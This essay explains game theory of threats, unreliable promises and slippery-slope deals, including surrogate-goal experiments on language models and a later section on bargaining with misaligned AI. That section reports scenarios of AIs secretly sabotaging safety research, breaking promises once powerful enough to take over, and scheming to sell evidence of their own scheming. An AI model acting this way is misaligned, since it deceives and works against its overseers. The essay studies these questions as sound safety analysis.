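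The same method works in Chicken. With the payoffs above, a fair coin toss gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver throws out his wheel and the other swerves with probability *p*, the first driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 if *p* is below about 97.1 per cent. So the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time. The driver without a wheel then averages 1.85, which is less than he would have got by agreeing to the coin toss.

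Under this rule, the other driver averages −3.97 against someone who has already thrown out his wheel, whereas she would lose only 1 by always swerving. Like any policy of refusal, the rule has to make up for this loss by preventing threats. We can assume that everyone throws out his wheel against drivers who always swerve, and that drivers who follow the rule get their coin toss whenever the opponent keeps his wheel. The rule is then worthwhile as long as no more than half of opponents throw out their wheels anyway. Never swerving is worthwhile only if fewer than 3 per cent do. The main attraction of conceding at random is that it can remain worthwhile even when many threateners cannot be deterred.

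### What random concession requires

The threatener has to know fairly exactly how likely his target is to give in. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time but he thinks she swerves 99 per cent of the time, he expects to gain 3.95 by throwing out his wheel, so he goes ahead. He could hardly learn the true figure by watching her, because she refuses to swerve only about once in 33 encounters. A computer program could show others its code, and an institution could publish its rule. But if a government published the odds that it would ransom a hostage, people would soon accuse it of gambling with lives.

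A target that rolls a die to decide whether to concede would also have to accept the result. If the result is to refuse, the threat has already been made and refusing will only do harm, so Kavka's problem returns in full. Randomizing makes this situation rarer, but a threatener who suspects that the target will keep rolling until the result is to concede has no reason to be deterred.

The target also needs to know how much the threatener could lose. Suppose the driver without a wheel would lose only 20 in a crash, because his car is better armoured than it looks. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, he averages 4.25 and gains by making the threat. She would have to swerve less than 88 per cent of the time to deter him. Because the rule has her yield more often to those with more to lose, threateners have a reason to exaggerate how much a conflict would hurt them. Advocates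 of the rule advise a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all, which is the flat refusal the rule was meant to replace.

Small disagreements about fairness cause less trouble. If the proposer sincerely believes she deserves $6 of the $10, she offers $4, and the deal fails about one time in six. If she believes she deserves $8, it fails three times in eight. Kokotajlo's two AI systems might avoid most of their wars this way. But a real dispute can involve many issues, and the parties' ideas of a fair settlement may be so far apart that the rule destroys nearly as much value as flat refusal would. Players who revise their idea of fairness after each failure would reach more deals, but anyone who noticed this could profit by refusing to revise their own.

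The rule helps least when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. The acquaintance loses only 5 by exposing the husband, so blackmail becomes profitable if the husband pays more than about a third of the time. If someone threatens him anyway, he loses about 70 on average, not much better than the 100 he would lose by always refusing. If the acquaintance lost 50 by exposing him, the husband could pay five times out of six and lose about 25 on average. If the acquaintance lost nothing, the husband would have to refuse every time. A ransomware gang is close to this last case, because it loses almost nothing by publishing stolen files. Two nuclear powers are much more like the drivers.

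### A harmless thing to threaten

Random concession reduces the number of threats carried out, but not the harm that each one does. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann proposed a way to reduce that harm. An agent who might face threats would adopt a surrogate goal, an extra aim that means nothing to it, in the hope that threateners will target this goal instead of what the agent cares about.

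In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her preferences so that she would also hate for anyone to create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice responds just as she would have responded to a death threat, which may mean paying. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

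Baumann acknowledges that this does nothing to stop extortion. Bob gets as much money as before and may use it to become more powerful. Most people can't choose to care about platinum spheres, although Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for the country's real success. He mainly had advanced AI systems in mind, because designers could give them such a goal from the start. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, published by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea there in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year.

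For this to work, Bob must believe that Alice has really changed, or he will go on threatening her life. Convincing him is hard because, once she has changed, she has good reason to hide it from anyone who might make spheres. Her new goal must also not distract her in ordinary life, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs by accident. And it must be separate from her old goal. If her surrogate goal were preventing murder, a death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her. Baumann suggests that Alice should mind bigger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat to her life.

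The threat to make the sphere also has to be about as attractive to Bob as the threat to kill Alice. If making the sphere is harder than killing her, Bob still threatens her life, and if it is much easier, she invites more extortion than before. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines what happens when only the threatener knows how much utility he would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to his reputation. Suppose one threatener would lose 3 by killing Alice and another would lose 7, while either would lose 5 by making the sphere. The first would still threaten her life. If making the sphere lost them only 2, both would threaten to make it instead, but they would also lose less by carrying out a threat than they did before. Alice can't tailor the sphere to each threatener if she can't observe his circumstances.

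Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea but thought it failed for another reason. Once Alice truly hates the sphere, she has a motive to protect herself from sphere threats by adopting another surrogate goal or getting rid of this one. Baumann answers that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals. An agent that follows a policy chosen in advance could treat threats to make spheres as seriously as threats to its life without changing its preferences.

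### Agreements that are safe whatever the bargaining strategy

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and, in the usual sense, somebody better off. They call a change safe if the parties can be sure that it won't leave any of them worse off, without having to predict how they would otherwise have bargained.

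In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead agree to send only their leaders and no armies. In addition, each tells its commission to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war:

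| | Value with armies | Value with leaders only | Value the commissions are told to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each | −3 each |
| One demands it and the other holds back | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have started a war, the two leaders instead meet in the desert and argue. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the agreement can only help them.

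This is an advantage over agreeing on a fair outcome. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, each driver in Chicken may expect the other to swerve. Each then expects to get 5, so both see a coin toss worth 2 as a loss. Even a driver who privately expected to swerve would have a reason to deny it during negotiations.

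Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players in a game of Chicken each write down a move, reveal it, and then do whatever a binding agreement prescribes for that pair of moves. In their version of the game, a crash gives each player −9. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if only one does, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One player can also surrender completely, which gives the opponent 8 and the surrendering player 0. No sensible player would choose this, but the agreement can use it. If that player writes "swerve" and the other writes "dare", the first surrenders and the second hands back 3 of the 8, so they end up with 3 and 5 respectively. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a real crash only five times in twelve. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so neither player ends up worse off, and both have the same reasons for choosing each move as before.

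Such an agreement doesn't always exist. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe improvements were substantially more common when the players could pay each other. If the players can also trade with an outsider, who in effect sells them insurance against the nominal result, safe improvements exist in nearly every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

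All this assumes that people will play two games the same way if the payoffs match, but a commission might find it hard to dread a meeting of leaders as much as a war. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if Bobbesia sends only its leader, Aliceland can send an army and take the desert. The agreement could also lead the countries to demand more. If Aliceland knows that a clash would be harmless, it might appoint a more aggressive commission. Bobbesia would foresee this and might refuse to take part.

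Such agreements may be easier for computer programs that can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), describe programs that work out what they would have done by default and, if the result would be a wasteful clash, renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both. But reading code can also make conflict worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it makes aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting.

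### Surrogate goals in language models

The first experiments on surrogate goals appeared in April 2026. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, respond to a harmless threat (to burn money) exactly as they would to a harmful one.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with several versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Another version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore. The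 models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the models gave in.

They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
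- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations were meant to stop the model from refusing on the grounds that burning money would not hurt the user. If the first two steps work perfectly, nothing in the conversation where the model decides whether to pay shows that the threat was harmless.

The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. Much more capable models have since replaced them all, so the results may not carry over to current systems. The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing them. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

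Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most alike. The three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order was the same across the models. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own answers worked better than using answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

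Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether any threatener would switch to burning money. Their agents treated the two threats alike, so a threatener would have had no reason to prefer the harmless one. A designer could give threateners a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this would also change how it treated threateners who had never heard of surrogate goals. Real targets can also do more than pay or refuse. Someone facing a hostile advertising campaign might run their own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response would be if the threatener burned money instead.

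An agent that has learned to dread burning money might also try to prevent it when nobody has made a threat, perhaps by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they did not. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

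## Deals with partners who may not keep their word

Some of the worst deals involve no threat. Somebody offers money, peace or later help in exchange for something now, and never delivers. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, approached this problem from the promiser's side. He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and he stops the only other driver. He has no money on him, but promises her a great reward if she drives him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break his promise. She can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night. He can't simply decide to keep his word, for the same reason that Kavka's toxin drinker can't simply decide to drink.

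Decision theorists call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker and usually give it higher stakes. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the fare is $1,000, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If she misjudges honest and dishonest travellers equally often, someone who would pay loses an average of $10,990, and someone who would not pay loses $990,000. Followers of CDT and EDT see no reason to pay once they have reached the city, so the driver usually leaves them to die in the desert, while FDT recommends paying. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a short explanation of the problem, points out that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces. With these numbers, payers do better than non-payers if she is right slightly more than half the time.

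Someone considering a deal with a partner who may not keep their word is like a driver deciding whether to pick up a stranded traveller who promises to pay her later. Suppose the trip costs her $100 and every traveller promises $1,000, but only one in a hundred would really pay. If she can't tell them apart, a trip brings in $10 on average, so she should drive past everyone, including the honest ones. If she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy, half of the travellers who pass her test are honest, and giving them a lift brings in $500 on average. A promise is therefore worth something to her only if the traveller would keep it and she can tell that he would, so an honest traveller who seems dishonest gets left behind.

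### When a promise is worth accepting

Let *p* be the chance that the partner keeps its word, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the value of what one hands over. If the alternative is no deal, the deal is worth accepting when *pB* > *C*. Someone who pays 20 for a promise worth 100 needs to be more than 20 per cent sure that the partner will keep it.

An estimate of *C* can easily omit the risk that a partner may become more powerful through the deal and use that power against the person who supplied it. If a partner that breaks its word can also do harm *H* with what it has received, the condition becomes *pB* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*. In the example above, a harm of 200 raises the required confidence from 20 to 73 per cent.

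The partner's new power can also reduce *p*, because a partner that no longer fears punishment has less reason to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the two sides can't reach an agreement now to cooperate later, even though both would gain from it, because they know that one of them will prefer to break it when the time comes.

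Suppose two states divide an income of 100 in each of two years. Either can start a war, which destroys a fifth of that year's income and, if it happens in the first year, a fifth of the second year's too. The winner takes the rest. The older state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 20 per cent chance in the second, because the other state is growing. The rising state generously offers the older state all of the first year's income and 30 of the second year's.

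| | Older state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 128 on average | 32 on average |
| The deal, if the rising state keeps it | 130 | 70 |
| The deal, if the rising state pays only what it must | 116 | 84 |

Both sides prefer the promised deal to war, but the deal fails because the balance of power shifts too fast. Next year the older state would have only a 20 per cent chance of winning 80, so it could expect only 16 from fighting. The rising state could then give it 16 instead of the promised 30, and the older state would gain nothing by going to war. The older state foresees this and fights now. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, it could count on at least 32 next year and would accept the deal.

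Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars had focused too much on explaining war by each side's private information about its strength or resolve. He thought this often explained long wars poorly. After years of fighting, the two sides should know a good deal about each other, but they may still have no way to trust each other's promises.

Partners that grow more powerful have often broken their word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of European colonists who drove Native American tribes off land guaranteed to them by treaty, once the tribes could no longer resist. In eighteenth-century Bengal, the army commander Mir Jafar became ruler with the East India Company's backing, and the company soon took over the region itself. The supplement acknowledges that some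 Europeans mostly kept their treaties and that many rulers have rewarded supporters they no longer needed. So *p* can stay above zero when the penalty disappears, but it then depends almost entirely on the partner's character.

### Safeguards and how they fail

A simple safeguard is to trade in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. If a trader can gain 10 by keeping one instalment without paying for it, and earns 4 on each honest exchange, he should stay honest as long as he expects at least three more exchanges. But if both sides know which exchange will be the last, he will cheat on it. Neither side then has a reason to be honest in the exchange before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, as in Selten's chain store game. An uncertain end date helps, unless one side expects that it will soon be strong enough to take what it wants without trading. Some things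 also can't be traded in instalments, such as a secret, which the partner has in full once he hears it.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment and releases it after delivery, which protects both sides. The third party must be honest and able to tell whether the partner has delivered. Escrow would work for a ransomware gang's decryption key, which the victim can test, but not for its promise to delete stolen files. Escrow also fails if the partner is strong enough to rob the third party.

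In ordinary business, courts remove most of these worries because they can punish a partner who cheats. Medieval merchants trading abroad faced rulers whom no court could punish. *Greif Milgrom and Weingast Coordination Commitment and Enforcement*, adambrown.info's summary of work by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast, describes their theory that merchant guilds made punishment possible by organising all their members to stop trading with a ruler who cheated one of them. Rulers encouraged guilds because merchants could trust the promises of a ruler they were able to punish. Trade grew when guilds formed, which counts against the rival theory that they were just cartels, since cartels should have reduced it.

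Partners can also exchange hostages, which in business usually means deposits or specialised investments that each would lose by walking away. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasted such commitments, which are mutual and protect a relationship, with credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to get an advantage. Both tend to involve investments that the parties can't undo. A hostage lowers the gain from cheating and may compensate the victim, and being willing to give one is some evidence of good intentions. But it has to be worth more to the giver than cheating would be, and it tempts the holder to keep it. A cash deposit of 50 protects against a partner who could gain 40 by cheating, but the holder might keep the deposit. Something that only the giver values, such as a family portrait, tempts the holder less but wouldn't compensate him if the giver cheated.

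The weaker side can sometimes make the dangerous side perform first. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied late precolonial west central Africa, where middlemen were strong enough to rob the producers they traded with and no government stopped them. One way the producers responded was by buying on credit. A middleman who had already handed over his goods could collect what he was owed only if the producers were alive, free and able to produce it. This reverses the usual advice never to extend credit to a stranger, because here the weaker side is the borrower.

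When people have no other assurance that a partner will keep a deal, they rely on the partner's hope of future business. Schou (2013) discussed a joke in which the devil keeps his deals because he is immortal, and betraying anyone would put an infinite number of later deals at risk. Schou pointed out that this reasoning is valid only if every future client hears about every betrayal. If the devil's clients are mostly Satanists in small covens, each of them knows about only a few other contracts.

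The devil should then keep his word to everyone in a coven with outside contacts. He should cheat a Satanist who verifiably belongs to no coven, the last client in a coven with no outside contacts, and anyone making a bargain on their deathbed. In a coven with no outside contacts, he can also cheat earlier, as soon as one betrayal is worth more to him than all the remaining contracts. If he expects each remaining client to bring him 10 and can gain 35 by cheating one, he keeps his word while at least four others are left. Schou suggested that Satanists set up international organisations and a soul exchange that keeps records of customer satisfaction.

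A long list of satisfied clients shows that a wicked partner keeps his word when others are watching and he expects more business. It is much weaker evidence of how he will treat a client whose complaints nobody will hear, or whose deal is so large that he can retire on it.

### What an offer reveals

The partner usually knows more than anyone else about whether it will perform and what its goods are worth, so its willingness to trade is evidence about both. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how badly this unequal knowledge can damage a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $6,000, owners sell only cars that they value at $6,000 or less. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to them and $4,500 to buyers,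 so buyers lose $1,500 on average. If the price falls, owners of the better cars stop selling, and buyers still lose an average of a quarter of what they pay. Buyers therefore expect to lose money at any price, even though every car is worth more to them than to its owner.

A buyer who can't inspect cars may be more likely to get a broken one than the overall share of broken cars suggests. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it is broken, with an asking price of $8,000. He should buy only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that it works. But if the salesmen can tell that he knows nothing about cars, they bring out the broken ones. A salesman might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else, so a good record with mechanics doesn't show that he will be honest with other buyers.

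The same reasoning applies more strongly when the other party is hostile. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a rival's patent is worth its price. The rival, which knows whether it is, would always offer to sell a worthless patent but would offer a valuable one only a quarter of the time, when it was short of cash. If the rival offers to sell, the company should lower its estimate from 50 to 20 per cent.

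Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. It applies when two investors have already made every exchange that suits them both, and each then learns something privately about a share. If one offers to sell and the other is willing to buy, each should wonder what the other knows. The theorem implies that private information alone can't give both a reason to trade if they started with the same probabilities, neither likes risk for its own sake, and it is common knowledge that both are rational and willing to trade. Common knowledge means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

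These assumptions are strong. People start with different opinions and overrate their own judgement, which is one reason stock markets are so busy. More importantly, most deals begin while there are still useful exchanges to make. A baker sells bread because he has more than he can eat, and his eagerness to sell is no reason to suspect the bread. Even enemies at war can both gain by exchanging wounded prisoners. An offer from a hostile party is most suspicious when the party's only apparent reason for making it is that it expects the other side to lose. If the deal would meet an obvious need of the hostile party, its willingness to trade is weaker evidence against the deal.

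### Promises too large to check

If a deal is worth accepting whenever *pB* > *C*, a distrusted partner can try to compensate for a low *p* by promising more. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in a 2007 essay and named the problem Pascal's mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* sets out a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger asks his victim how likely he is to honour any deal he offers, and the victim says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for 20 now and promises 100 quadrillion tomorrow. Multiplying the promise by its probability gives 100, so the victim gains 80 on average by handing over the money. The mugger can repeat this until the victim has nothing left.

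Almost everyone agrees that the victim should refuse, but it is hard to explain why. One reply is to put an upper limit on how much anything can be worth. With a limit of 20 billion, the victim should pay only if the chance of getting that much is better than one in a billion. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. An immortal being that reached its limit would have no reason to do anything more, and a mugger could still exploit a being whose limit was very high.

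Treating very small probabilities as zero also leads people to accept bad bets. Suppose someone ignores any chance of one in twenty or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die and pay him a penny on every number except 20, when he must hand over a fortune. He accepts because he treats the chance of losing as zero, and if he keeps taking the bet, he will soon lose. A lower cut-off has the same problem if the die has more sides.

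The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability we assign to a promise should fall in proportion to the number of people it would affect, because very few people are ever in a position to affect the lives of quadrillions of others. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this rule would also make people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary projects. Climate policy could affect billions or trillions of future people, but the chance that humanity can do anything about global warming is surely better than one in a trillion.

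The philosopher Peter Baumann (not the Baumann who proposed surrogate goals) rejected the mugger's opening question. He argued that nobody should state one probability for every promise, because a mugger is more likely to pay back $10 than $1,000. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* builds on this by proposing that the probability should be inversely proportional to the amount promised. If the chance of receiving *N* dollars is 5/*N*, every promise has an expected value of $5, and the victim never pays $20 for one. If the probability falls more slowly than that, the mugger can succeed by promising a larger amount. If it falls faster, he can ask for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time, and get the $20 that the victim would have refused to pay at once. The essay expresses some reservations about this rule, and it is hard to see why the probabilities of all possible promises should follow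 such a neat formula.

What an offer reveals about the person making it may be a better guide here than any formula. The mugger chose the size of his promise after hearing how unlikely the victim thought it was, so the size reflects what it would take to get the victim's money and is not evidence of what the mugger can deliver. A partner who answers every doubt with a bigger promise, instead of something that can be checked, gives a reason to trust him less.

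### Bargaining with misaligned AI systems

All these difficulties arise in a recent dispute about whether people could bargain with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the simplest proposal, people let a young AI become far more capable than they are, and in return it promises to spend part of what it gains on a future they would want.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues for refusing such a deal, because the AI would have no reason to keep its side. People often keep promises out of a sense of honour, which evolved because a good reputation was useful to our ancestors. Training is unlikely to give a machine the same instinct. Once the AI is far stronger than humanity, nobody can punish it, so its position resembles that of the rising state. The AI might sincerely mean its promise and still break it later, much as few adults feel bound by what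 they promised at the age of four.

On this view, an AI's ability to bind itself to a promise would not help much, because people couldn't tell whether it had done so. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI will keep its promise to hand over half of everything it gains. The laboratory releases the AI because receiving a quarter of the gains, on average, is better than the laboratory's other prospects. It would also have released an AI that looked the same but planned to break the promise, so keeping the promise gains the AI nothing. The laboratory is like a driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem who can't read faces. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would have to trust the tools.

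Computer programs can sometimes verify that they will cooperate with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute studied a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code looks quite different. Two very advanced AIs might do something similar, but people don't understand an AI's internal workings well enough to take part. If they could predict that well how an AI would behave once it had grown more powerful, they could probably use the same knowledge to build one they didn't need to bargain with.

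Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes a different deal with a weaker partner, an AI that secretly works against its developers but has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining much control over the future. The AI can expect its developers to replace it soon with a more capable system that may not share its goals, so it has some reason to fear its successor as much as people do. In return for payment, it could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security flaws.

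The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people were better able to check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1 per cent chance of winning everything by itself would find an offer of 2 per cent of everything attractive if it thought people were more than 50 per cent likely to pay. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that they would choose $40 for certain over a 50 per cent chance of $100. Such an AI would accept much less in return for giving up a small chance of a successful rebellion.

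The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI with large ambitions would probably ignore the offer and try to take over. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether there will be a useful period when an AI is capable enough to help but too weak to betray anyone. If AI capabilities jump quickly, that period could be very short.

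Redwood's proposal also reverses the roles in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the AI performs first and people promise to pay later. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a LessWrong essay from November 2025, argues that the AI should not believe such a promise. In its story, someone at an AI company suggests promising an AI shares in the company if a panel of judges decides in ten years that the AI did its work properly. A colleague asks why the company should actually hand over the shares, since it controls everything the AI sees and could forge the contract to get the same work for less.

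The argument has four premises: (1) for every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI can't tell apart from it; (2) the AI therefore responds to both in the same way; (3) the deceptive offer is cheaper; and (4) a developer should choose the cheaper of two offers that produce the same behaviour. If all four are true, no rational developer makes an honest offer. An AI that can follow the argument will then distrust every offer, so the deceptive ones won't work either.

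Readers disputed the first premise and the last. Convincing forgeries may be harder to make than the story suggests. One reader cited a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 became suspicious partly because of the word "the" in an instruction about reading emails. An AI could also ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a message from an outsider whose way of writing it knows well. As for the last premise, later AIs may learn of a deception that works today and then refuse to deal. Another reader replied that a record of honest deals could build trust, but worried that the early deals would be small and the important ones few. As with the devil's last client, a good record gives little reason for trust if the relationship will end soon after the stakes become large.

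*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about the AI's side of the problem. An AI might reason that if people have deceived it about everything, nothing it does will matter, so it may as well assume the world is roughly as it seems. An AI that does AI research for its developers also needs accurate knowledge of how people can deceive AIs, which would help it judge which evidence would be hard to forge. This is plausible for future systems, but the essay concedes that developers can currently tamper with everything an AI learns, during and after training.

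Even a genuine payment might not last. Someone could put money in an account for the AI, give it the password and empty the account the next day, and the AI would have no legal standing to complain. An AI company also can't promise a share of the distant future on behalf of everyone else. The essay therefore favours payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the AI to confirm. People should likewise ask for things they can check at once, such as proof that the AI sabotaged earlier research. It is much harder to confirm that an AI did its best on a difficult research problem, and hardest to confirm that it has given up any plan to seize power.

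Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small trial in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. In one version, they promised up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it objected. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than offering to pass its objections on to Fish. The trial therefore shows that a model may respond to an offer, but not that it does so because of the payment.

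Researchers also routinely mislead AIs to test them, sometimes with situations that look like deals. Alexa Pan of Redwood told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary of real offers. One proposed remedy is a marker that developers would attach only to true statements, along with compensation for AIs they have deceived in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no powerful AI to keep a bargain, still think people should never make one they intend to break. They object even to promising ChatGPT money for a better answer and never paying it.

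Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer notes that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed against it, an AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A company could reduce this risk by paying only for evidence of sabotage that happened before it announced the reward, provided it can establish the date. For this to work, the AI would also have to believe that the company won't make the same offer again.

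## How dealing with a harmful partner can change the one who deals

Some harmful partners pay promptly and keep every promise. The husband could completely trust an acquaintance who only wanted small favours at the office, and still have a reason to refuse, because doing the favours may change the husband. This argument has three premises:

1. Making or carrying out a deal can alter a person's values or judgement.
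2. He will assess the next deal with his altered values or judgement.
3. There will be a next deal.

If all three are true, someone may accept a series of deals that each look fine and end up in a position he would never have agreed to if he had seen the whole series at the start. The argument doesn't cover every deal with a bad person. For example, someone who sells a car to a gangster and never sees him again probably won't change much.

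Deals can also make later refusals harder without changing anyone's values or judgement. Each favour gives the acquaintance another secret to hold over the husband, who might keep complying out of fear even though he hates what he does and would refuse if he could.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for $1 million, because he knows he would kill people and doesn't want them to die. The person then offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

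Suppose the original Gandhi thinks it safe to go down to 95 per cent of his old reluctance to murder, but no further, so he plans to take five pills. The Gandhi at 95 per cent then decides whether to take a sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks the original was rather too strict. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself 5 points lower, this one is happy to go down to 90, and the Gandhi at 90 is happy to go down to 85. This continues until, after a hundred pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder.

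Gandhi's mistake is measuring each step from his current position. If he always measured from 100, the same tolerance of 5 points would stop him at 95. But he can't count on doing that, because the pills also weaken his attachment to the original standard.

A Gandhi who foresaw all this might refuse even the first pill, but he would then forgo $5 million for a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he instead choose a stopping point in advance and make it hard to pass. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or he could leave his treasured possessions with a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The possessions must be worth more to him than the money he would gain by continuing from 95 per cent, which is $5 million if he then hopes to stop at 90.

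Why the oath should work is less obvious, since the Gandhi at 95 per cent would love to break it and swear a new one at 90. Alexander explains this with a computer game that he wants to stop playing at midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 so do ten more. But if midnight was the only limit he took seriously, he can see that playing past it probably means playing all night, and this scares him into stopping. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after Schelling's idea that an arbitrary point can matter just because it stands out. Gandhi's oath can hold in the same way if the Gandhi at 95 per cent still dreads becoming a murderer and expects that nothing will stop him after the sixth pill. At 20 per cent he might not dread it enough, so he should choose his limit early.

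Alexander thinks real slopes resemble this one only when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change, which often doesn't happen. He notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and people there seem content with that exception to free speech.

Not every change of values is a corruption. Someone who starts trading with foreigners he despises may come to like them, though he might have refused to trade if he had known this beforehand. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to trust the earlier judgement over the later one. In Gandhi's case, the reason is that a drug changed his mind without teaching him anything about whether murder is wrong. The husband's case is less clear, because he may say that a year at the office has taught him how business really works.

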